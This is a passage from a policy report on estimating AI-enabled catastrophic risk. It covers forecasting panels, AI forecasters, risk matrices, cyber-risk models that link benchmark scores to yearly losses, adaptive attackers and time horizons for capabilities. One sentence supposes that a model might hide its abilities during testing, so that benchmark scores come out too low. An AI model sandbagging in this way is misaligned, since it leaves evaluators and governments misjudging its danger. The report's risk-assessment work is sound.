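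The choice of method hardly matters when estimates are near the middle of the scale. For example, estimates of 20, 35 and 50 per cent combine to 35 per cent by one method and 34 per cent by the other. This helps to explain why Anderson-Samways and Delaney got broadly similar results when they tried other statistical techniques. The choice matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, so a group should choose its method before it sees the estimates, and keep every individual estimate on file.

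### How the panels have done

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Specialists in catastrophic risks argued with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, as the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. The specialists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, and months of argument did not close the gap.

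Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concerned AI milestones, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
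| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is a bad record, but it is closer to one large error than four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is a strong reason to ask several people. But short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on long-range risk, so the scores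 don't show whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is nearer the truth.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters, on questions closer to those an assessment group has to answer. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

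The experts also estimated what safeguards would achieve. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent. They put the risk at 0.4 per cent if developers also kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their refusals, and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate is a judgement about measures nobody had tested at such a scale, and it no longer holds once an open-weight model has the same ability.

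Experts do not appear to have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5 per cent after o3 met the condition. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters some months later, the median for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, on a slightly wider definition that also counted $1 trillion in damage. This may be because the two panels had different members, but people may also care less about a test once a model has passed it. A group should therefore ask its experts again when a condition is met, instead of relying on an old survey.

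Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters erred in the opposite direction. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of beginners with AI models to complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Virologists, who know the work best, predicted 40 per cent. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent, about three times the actual rate. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

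Panels have underestimated how fast models improve on tests and overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped beginners in practice. A group can ask about test scores and real-world effects separately and check each kind of forecast against its own track record, since adjusting every forecast upwards cannot correct both errors.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) makes such checks easier because it surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI models would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that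 tests AI models, measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Almost all the progress that the median expert expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked experts about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The median expert put it at 1 per cent by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5 per cent if it is rapid. Separate estimates for slow and rapid progress are more useful to a government than a single figure, because it can track how fast AI is progressing and see which estimate applies.

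Respondents to the same survey gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, export controls were imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but these did not count as such a restriction because both models were already out. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because the government requested it but did not order it. Whoever writes a forecasting question has to decide how to treat such cases in advance, or people will argue about the wording afterwards.

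### AI systems as forecasters

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and AI forecasters are now a serious alternative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. The choice of system still matters, because a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every bot.

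These contests mostly ask about events that resolve within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies the kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet been shown to perform well, which are also the kinds an assessment group most needs to ask. One kind is conditional, such as how the chance of a major attack changes if the government delays a particular model. In a test about a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Causal questions, such as whether the delay itself reduces the chance of an attack, are harder still. Governments may delay a model because it is dangerous, so attacks could be more common after delays even if every delay reduced the risk.

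Human and machine forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, the leading ones of both kinds have underestimated it every year. For example, he says that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless publishes forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast from four leading models was a 6 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, with individual forecasts ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Experts in LEAP gave 2 per cent on a similar definition. The models' forecasts were 0.01 per cent for the next 12 months and 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030, which implies that the yearly risk rises about fourteenfold after the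 first year. That may be reasonable if AI improves quickly, but a reviewer should prompt the models for a justification.

Before relying on forecasts from AI models, a group would want evidence that the models have been accurate on resolved questions of the same kind, including conditional questions and questions about AI. It would also want evidence that a model's answers stay consistent when a question is reworded or split into parts. Four models with similar training data are less independent than four people, and if that data includes the published expert surveys, the models' agreement with experts is weak evidence of accuracy. Using a model to forecast how dangerous models are may also create a conflict of interest. Queries sent to a company's servers can reveal what a government is worried about, so sensitive questions need a copy of the model that runs on secure government machines.

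For now, it makes sense to record AI forecasts separately from those of a human panel, and to use them to flag when the panel should meet again, since they can be updated every day. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also argues for combining human and AI forecasts, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in that conclusion.

### Wording the result

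Readers attach very different numbers to words such as "unlikely". The US intelligence community deals with this through Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ties each phrase to a band of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
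| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale suits questions such as whether a rival state will release an equally capable model within a year, but it works badly for catastrophes. The biological-risk panel's baseline of 0.3 per cent lies below the lowest band, and its higher figure of 1.5 per cent counts as "almost no chance", so the scale's wording would barely reflect a fivefold rise in the danger of an epidemic. For rare events, a group should give the number itself, preferably as a frequency such as "3 in 1,000 a year".

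ICD 203 also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, and confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that a fair coin will land heads, but low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that there will be a coup in a country with no reliable reporting. New information could change the coup estimate a great deal, so an official might reasonably wait for it.

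Averaging experts' estimates hides dissent, so the written result has to report it. In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its disagreement with the finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, and readers of the full document could see its reasons. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers also need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, because research can resolve only some of these disagreements.

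With the three invented estimates from earlier, a finding might read:

> The panel's median estimate is a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack in 2028. Individual estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The group has low confidence in this estimate, because no comparable attack has occurred and there is little evidence about criminals' plans. One member dissents and puts the chance at 1 in 10, because she expects criminals to steal the model within a year. The group would ask the panel again if it found evidence of an attempted theft.

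## Estimating harm from measured capability

A panel can estimate the probability of one attack, and a cyber range can show whether an AI model can carry it out. Officials allocating a budget also need to know how much harm to expect in a year, how much of it comes from AI, and how it compares with harm from floods or power cuts. Britain compares these risks using a matrix of likelihood and impact. Researchers led from SaferAI, a non-profit, have built risk models that convert a benchmark score into an estimate of yearly damage in dollars.

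### The likelihood and impact matrix

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July and is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains how officials place each one:

1. The department that owns the risk writes a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version once it has set aside highly unlikely extremes.
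2. It estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once, within two years for malicious risks and five for the rest. For an attack, it weighs the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combines them into one percentage.
3. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, from human welfare to international relations, and officials combine these into one impact score.
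4. Outside experts challenge the figures, and officials rate their confidence in them.

The result is a point on a grid with five likelihood columns: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2–1 per cent, 1–5 per cent, 5–25 per cent and above 25 per cent.

Tests of a frontier model mainly help estimate the attackers' capability in the second step. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a continuing pressure like climate change, and assesses such risks separately, so AI has no point of its own on the grid. Departments must instead show how AI worsens the sudden events they are responsible for. An assessment group can help by estimating how far a new model should move each point on the grid.

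Officials have good reasons to like the matrix. In a response to a parliamentary committee, the UK government praised the matrix's single, consistent method for malicious and other risks, which lets a minister see a cyber attack and a heatwave on one page. According to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), using a worst case for every risk avoids comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. The matrix also helps officials plan, since risks in the red corner are likely to need their own plans, while generic plans can cover many of the others.

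### What the matrix hides

Suppose a department puts the chance of a ransom attack closing 20 hospitals at 1.5 per cent over two years, and a new model raises it to 4.5 per cent (invented figures). The probability has tripled, but the likelihood score is still 3. A further rise to 5.5 per cent would change the score, though that increase matters much less.

The different time windows also distort the comparison. A 5 per cent chance over two years (about 2.5 per cent a year) appears in the same column as a 5 per cent chance over five years (about 1 per cent a year).

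A matrix can also produce cruder errors, such as ranking one risk above another that has a larger expected loss. Suppose an impact score of 3 covers losses from £1 billion to £10 billion, and a score of 4 covers £10 billion to £100 billion (again invented). A risk with a 24 per cent chance of costing £9 billion has an expected loss of £2.2 billion. One with a 6 per cent chance of costing £11 billion has an expected loss of only £0.7 billion, but it ranks higher because it has the same likelihood score and a higher impact score. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. When frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as is the case for many security risks, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

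Officials also group some sensitive risks and publish only the average score, so three risks with impact scores of 2, 2 and 5 would appear as a single 3. The Record noted that an earlier register rated cyber attacks on infrastructure, taken together, as "moderate", but failure of the electricity network as "catastrophic". The 2026 edition partly addresses this by listing cyber attacks on water infrastructure separately.

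A deeper problem is that each likelihood applies to one written scenario, the reasonable worst case. If an author makes that scenario harsher, the point moves up and to the left, to higher impact and lower likelihood, even if the danger itself is the same. According to NHS Providers (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain had relied too heavily on one scenario, pandemic influenza, and had neglected how one risk can set off another. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. The 2026 register still plots reasonable worst cases, though it gives several versions of some risks, such as three kinds of flood.

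A matrix is still a reasonable way to show ministers where risks lie, as long as someone has first estimated the likelihood and harm behind each score. For AI, that means connecting what a model can do to the damage attackers would cause with it.

### Four factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and attack method, which in cybersecurity gives about 560 possibilities. They then drop the implausible ones and favour those with a history, or where AI is likely to help most. For each scenario they split the risk into four factors:

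expected yearly loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

AI can affect each factor in a different way. It may let new groups join in, let existing groups attack more often, help more attacks succeed, or steer attackers towards richer victims. In this illustration, all the figures are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
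| Groups | 200 | 260 | 1.3 | 23% |
| Attempts per group a year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | 41% |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 36% |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1.0 | 0% |
| Expected yearly loss | $80 million | about $250 million | 3.1 | 100% |

The last column needs a rule, because the factors multiply. If the chance of success rises first, it adds $40 million to the original $80 million. If it rises last, after the groups and attempts have grown, it adds $83 million. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, since they turn multiplication into addition:

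share = ln(multiplier for the factor) / ln(multiplier for the total)

For attempts per group, that is ln 1.6 / ln 3.12, or 41 per cent.

These shares show where AI has made a difference, but defence may be cheapest elsewhere. Backups, for instance, would still reduce the loss from each successful attack, even though AI has not changed that loss.

### From a test score to a chance of success

The chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate as a single number, so Murray and colleagues break it into steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cybersecurity and takes the steps from the 14 "tactics" in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Each tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. The analysts include a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole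 attack fail.

The invented 4 and 6 per cent might break down like this:

| Step, given that the previous one worked | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get into the network | 25% | 30% |
| Run malicious code | 80% | 80% |
| Reach the important machines | 50% | 50% |
| Encrypt the files | 40% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 4% | 6% |

The words "given that the previous one worked" matter because ignoring them can lead to a large underestimate of the risk. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of four steps 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed only 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying that across four steps gives about 6 per cent. But 33 per cent of attacks would succeed, because a group that passes the first step is probably skilled.

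Some steps have alternatives. If an attacker can try both a phishing email with a 20 per cent chance and a software flaw with a 10 per cent chance, and the two are independent, the chance of getting in by at least one route is

0.20 + 0.10 − (0.20 × 0.10) = 28 per cent

An attacker who can try only one has to choose, and the model has a separate rule for that.

The analysts first estimate a baseline without useful AI, using police and industry statistics, past cases and expert review. To check the expert review, they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they gave one reviewer, along with the supporting reasons. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging but shows only that a specialist can catch planted errors.

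The analysts then link the baseline to AI through two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities, which a model has to find, exploit or fix. For each factor, experts see about five tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at this step if it had full access to a model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert has to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason.

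A Bayesian network combines these estimates. It is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Here the benchmark score points to the four factors and the attack steps, which lead to the yearly loss. To assess a new model, an analyst enters its score, and the network updates every estimate that depends on it. If testers are unsure of the score, the analyst can enter a range of possible scores with a probability for each.

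The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the experts are about the average loss. Drawing all the values from the same expert matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the rest.

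Experts who know both AI and cybersecurity are scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43, and nine agreed to take part, enough to cover only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates as five imaginary specialists and had one human expert check the results for implausible values.

### What the nine models gave

The scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Between them are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransom attacks on small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Murray and colleagues compared each baseline with the best models of October 2025 and with a hypothetical model that can do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

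The 2025 models raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because the estimators thought AI already helped substantially with researching victims and writing personalized messages. The hypothetical model raised expected losses well above the 2025 level. The models of late 2026, which can break through entire simulated company networks, are probably closer to that higher level.

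No single factor explains the increases. A factor that mattered greatly in one scenario could be unimportant in another, though the number of attempts per group was never the main driver. The estimators thought the risk of arrest and their lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Of the steps in an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The study found no clear sign that AI lets criminals take on bigger victims in ransom attacks, and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure.

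For ransom attacks on large firms and for state espionage, the models estimated that 2025 AI *reduced* the loss. The estimators said that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but part of the fall comes from how the method handles ranges. For quantities such as the number of groups, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 50 with a most likely value of 5, giving an average of 11.8. An estimator then decides that AI raises the most likely value to 6, but forgets how high the original range went and gives a range of only 3 to 12. The average falls by almost half, to 6.5, even though the most likely value rose by a fifth. Murray and colleagues saw their language models narrow the ranges in this way.

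The estimated increase in risk depends heavily on who estimates it. Only one scenario, ransom attacks on small firms, was estimated by both human experts and language models. The models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the loss per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying three quantities that are each 70 per cent lower gives a result 37 times lower, which helps to explain why the experts' estimated increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the models'. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The higher estimate should not be trusted automatically, because human specialists greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the 2025 biology laboratory trial.

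The human experts and the language models also made clear mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert hadn't noticed the baseline. The language models sometimes estimated less risk from a model that could do both the easier and the harder tasks than from one that could do only the easier tasks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and several of the limits they list would change the result a great deal:

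- The models assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. In the illustration, AI added $170 million a year. If only 40 per cent of attackers could get round the safeguards, and they were typical of the rest, it would add about $68 million.
- The models leave out defenders' use of AI. They cannot show whether giving a model to defenders first, as the US government arranged for GPT-5.6, would do more good than harm.
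- Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest estimated increase was in phishing.
- Baseline data are poor, since victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely publish their failures.
- The nine scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so their sum is not a national total.

An assessment group could fix some of this, because it may have access to classified reports of failed attacks and can ask its own testers for evidence on deception. Even before it has better numbers, the exercise can show which step most needs testing.

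### How errors combine

Return to the estimate of $250 million, and suppose that each of the four factors could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel. When *n* factors are each uncertain by a factor of *k*, the product is uncertain by about

*k*^√*n*

at the same level of confidence. Here that is 2², or four, so the range runs from about $62 million to $1 billion. If the errors all go the same way, nothing cancels and the uncertainty is *k*ⁿ, which is 2⁴, or 16. The range then runs from about $16 million to $4 billion. (Both results assume that doubling and halving are equally likely errors.)

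Errors in different factors are often correlated. If testers fail to bring out all of a model's abilities, its benchmark score will be too low, and so will every factor that depends on the score. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such a failure to outweigh every other source of uncertainty once analysts include it. A model that hid its abilities would also make the score and those factors too low. The factors can also influence one another. If more attacks succeed, more criminals will want to try, but the published risk models do not connect those two factors.

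Correlation between the errors changes the average as well as the range. Suppose $250 million is the median estimate, so that the true loss is equally likely to be higher or lower, and the ranges above are 90 per cent ranges. The average is then about $360 million if the errors are independent, and about $1 billion if they move together, because a few very high outcomes pull it up. An official who asks for "the expected loss" could therefore be given any of these three figures, all based on the same four estimates.

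Comparisons are more reliable than totals because errors in the baseline cancel out. If there are 400 groups where the analyst counted 200, and AI still adds 30 per cent, both the $80 million and the $250 million are half what they should be, but the threefold rise is correct. Errors in the estimated effect of AI do not cancel in this way. Analysts can therefore be more confident in a ranking of steps or measures than in the dollar figure, as long as each option uses the same baseline.

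### Attackers who adapt

The main objection to this kind of model is that a criminal, unlike a failing valve, chooses whom to attack and may change plans after seeing the defences.

The objection was raised most prominently in the United States, against a bioterrorism risk assessment that the Department of Homeland Security completed in 2006. The assessment used a large event tree. Experts supplied probabilities for terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use, and the model treated those decisions like chance events. The US National Research Council reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and advised against relying on it in that form. Its committee found mathematical and statistical mistakes, but its more fundamental criticism was that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who respond to what defenders do.

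In a hypothetical example, criminals attack clinics 100 times a year, either directly or through the clinics' software suppliers. They earn more when victims lose more. The government then pays for better protection at the clinics.

| Situation | Loss per direct attack | Loss per attack through a supplier | Share of attacks that are direct | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | £3 million | £2.5 million | 80% | £290 million |
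| After, if attackers keep their habits | £1 million | £2.5 million | 80% | £130 million |
| After, if attackers respond | £1 million | £2.5 million | 2% | £248 million |

A model with fixed probabilities predicts a saving of £160 million, but the real saving is £42 million because almost everyone switches to suppliers. AI safeguards could fail in the same way if attackers who lose access to a closed model move to an open-weight one.

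Game theory offers one way to treat an attacker's choice of plan as a decision rather than a matter of chance. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) models bioterrorism as a sequence in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses a plan, chance determines how far it succeeds, and the defender responds. The analyst works backwards from the end, finding the attacker's best plan for each possible defence, and then picks the defence that leaves the least harm.

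This approach relies on assumptions about what attackers want, what they can see and how well they plan. Profit is a fair guide to a ransom gang's aims, but a terrorist group may care about symbolism, or may copy a method it saw on the news. Attackers also make mistakes, and they may not know about defences that are kept secret.

A softer version lets attackers favour the better option without always choosing it:

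share choosing an option = e^(λ × its value) / the sum of e^(λ × value) over all options

If λ is zero, attackers choose at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always picking the best option. The third row of the table uses this rule. Before the change, 80 per cent of criminals chose the option worth £0.5 million more, which implies a λ of about 2.8 per million pounds. Applying the same λ to the new values gives the 2 per cent figure. An analyst can use attackers' past behaviour to estimate how readily they switch, though a gang with a new AI model may switch faster than it used to.

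There is also a case for using ordinary probabilities. An analyst who gives a 30 per cent chance that a gang will attack hospitals is describing their own uncertainty, and need not believe that the gang acts at random. Such an estimate is sensible for next year if defences stay as they are, but an official cannot use it to judge a new defence, because the defence changes the probability. Ezell and colleagues discussed the dispute in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010) and thought that no single method was likely to be enough.

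The AI models of 2025 are open to the same criticism. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers, defenders and police keep reacting to one another. They give the example of the Clop ransomware group, which used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but increasingly only steals it. A model of that group with an encryption step would soon be out of date. The practical answer is to use the network to estimate the present danger, and to ask separately how attackers would respond to each measure under consideration. People who attack systems for a living, such as a government's own penetration testers, can usually identify the next route in an afternoon.

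### False precision and extreme losses

Murray and colleagues argue for publishing even rough numbers, because experts can then find exactly where they disagree. A forecast that AI will multiply damage by ten is also easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a "significant" increase, which fits almost any outcome. Both arguments are sound, but they support showing how an estimate was reached, not just publishing the final number. A bare figure of $249.6 million, the illustration's unrounded result, would imply more precision than anyone has. It would be clumsier but much more honest to write "probably between $60 million and $1 billion, and at least twice that range if the test scores are misleading".

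Precise figures can also hide simple errors. The internal British guidance sets a minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 for including a risk, but gives this in brackets as 0.00001 per cent, which is 1 in 10 million.

Extreme losses are harder to handle than rounding. Insurers often use a model in which harmful events occur at random, at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The yearly total is the sum of those losses. Carpenter and colleagues adopt this model as a starting point for AI. To use it, an analyst must know how the loss sizes are distributed, including those of the largest losses, which may never have happened.

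Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spreads out of control and costs $10 billion, while the rest cost $2 million as before. Without AI there are 40 successes a year, so such a disaster happens about once in 25 years. There is a 67 per cent chance that an analyst's ten years of records contain no such disaster, in which case the analyst would estimate the average loss at $2 million, when the true average is about $12 million. With AI there are 125 successes a year, and the rare disasters have an expected cost of about $1.25 billion a year, five times as much as all the ordinary attacks.

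| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss from ordinary attacks | $80 million | $250 million |
| Expected loss from disasters | $400 million | $1.25 billion |
| Chance of at least one disaster in a year | 4% | 12% |

The four-factor method tends to miss this because it asks experts how uncertain they are about the average loss, and people struggle to include very rare events in an average. Murray and colleagues say this probably leads to underestimates, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. They also suggest decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a stated amount, which is the 12 per cent in the bottom row of the illustration. A finance ministry can plan for that in a way it cannot plan for the $1.5 billion average, because a loss of that size almost never occurs.

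Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for an attack that has never happened. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium-processing plant, the baseline is zero groups and zero attempts, and multiplying it still gives zero. Analysts then have to estimate the new numbers directly. A detailed scenario helps them estimate the damage, as it does for insurers who price the risk of a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. But there are no past cases to support an estimate of the likelihood, and analysts should say so beside the figure.

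## Forecasting capabilities

Analysts base their estimates of harm on the models that exist at the time. Hospitals need months to replace vulnerable software, and a power company may need years to rebuild its control systems, so an assessment group also has to forecast what models will be able to do by the time these defences are ready. Besides asking a panel, it can make this forecast in three main ways.

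| Method | What it assumes | When it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extending a trend in test results | Whatever drove past progress continues at the same pace | A new training method arrives, an input runs short, or models reach the top of the test |
| Combining scaling laws with projected computing power | More computing power keeps improving models in a regular way, and the improvement turns into useful skill | Progress comes mainly from better data or later stages of training, or spending on chips slows |
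| Modelling how AI speeds up AI research | Analysts know how much AI helps researchers, and how much faster research improves AI | Something else, such as chips for experiments, limits the gain |

### How testers build a time horizon

Trend extrapolation needs the least theory, and the UK AISI's work on hacking is the leading government example. It tracks a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in 2025 for software tasks. The UK AISI builds its version in four steps:

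1. Give each self-contained cyber task an expert time. The institute timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Run the models on every task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. Work out how success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time.
4. Take the most capable model at each date and fit an exponential curve through their horizons.

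The curve has the form

horizon after *t* months = starting horizon × 2^(*t* / doubling time)

The success rate chosen in the third step strongly affects the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve each time tasks become twice as long. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50 per cent success and 4 to 1 at 80 per cent, so the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long. A model with a three-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a 45-minute horizon at 80 per cent. Horizons at different success rates are therefore not comparable, but their doubling times are, as long as the odds keep falling with task length at the same rate.

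For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 80 per cent horizon was 16 minutes. The model would succeed four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the institute's tasks and the cap applies. It cannot necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

The token cap makes the horizon an underestimate of what a well-funded attacker could get from the model, but without the cap, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon.

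### From 8 months to 4.7

In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at 8 months. The UK AISI's trends report called this an upper bound, so the true pace could have been faster. In February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The later starting point may explain part of the difference. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. The institute said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

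The tests are poorly suited to settling that question. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for any of them. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Results like these show that a model's horizon is long, but they don't show how long it is. METR has a similar problem with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

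The trend also rests on few models, though no single one appears to be responsible for it. When the institute left out each in turn, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check would not reveal an error that affects all the recent models. Over 16 months, a 4.7-month doubling time gives 3.4 doublings. If experts' estimates for the longer tasks were double the true values, the latest horizons would be half as long, leaving 2.4 doublings and a doubling time of 6.7 months.

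Other groups' results help check the trend. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The UK AISI calculated the more recent METR figure below from METR's data, and the longer-run figure comes from Sarma and colleagues.

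| Source and subject | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI, cyber | Estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR, software | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | about 7 months |
| METR, software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

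The recent doubling times all lie between four and six months, which is good evidence about the pace of progress on well-defined technical tasks. The estimates are not fully independent, because all three groups use METR's method and any flaw in it would affect them all. The table also shows that the choice of starting date affects the estimate more than the choice of test does, so one official may hear that capabilities double every seven months and another that they double every four, based on the same data.

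Lyptus, like the UK AISI, found that measured performance depends on the token budget. When it raised the limit from two million to ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 per cent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a 5.7-month doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

A long horizon can also overstate practical usefulness. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark and that passed its automatic tests. This gap may be smaller for hacking, since an attacker's code only has to work once and doesn't need to be maintainable.

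### Two years on from 16 minutes

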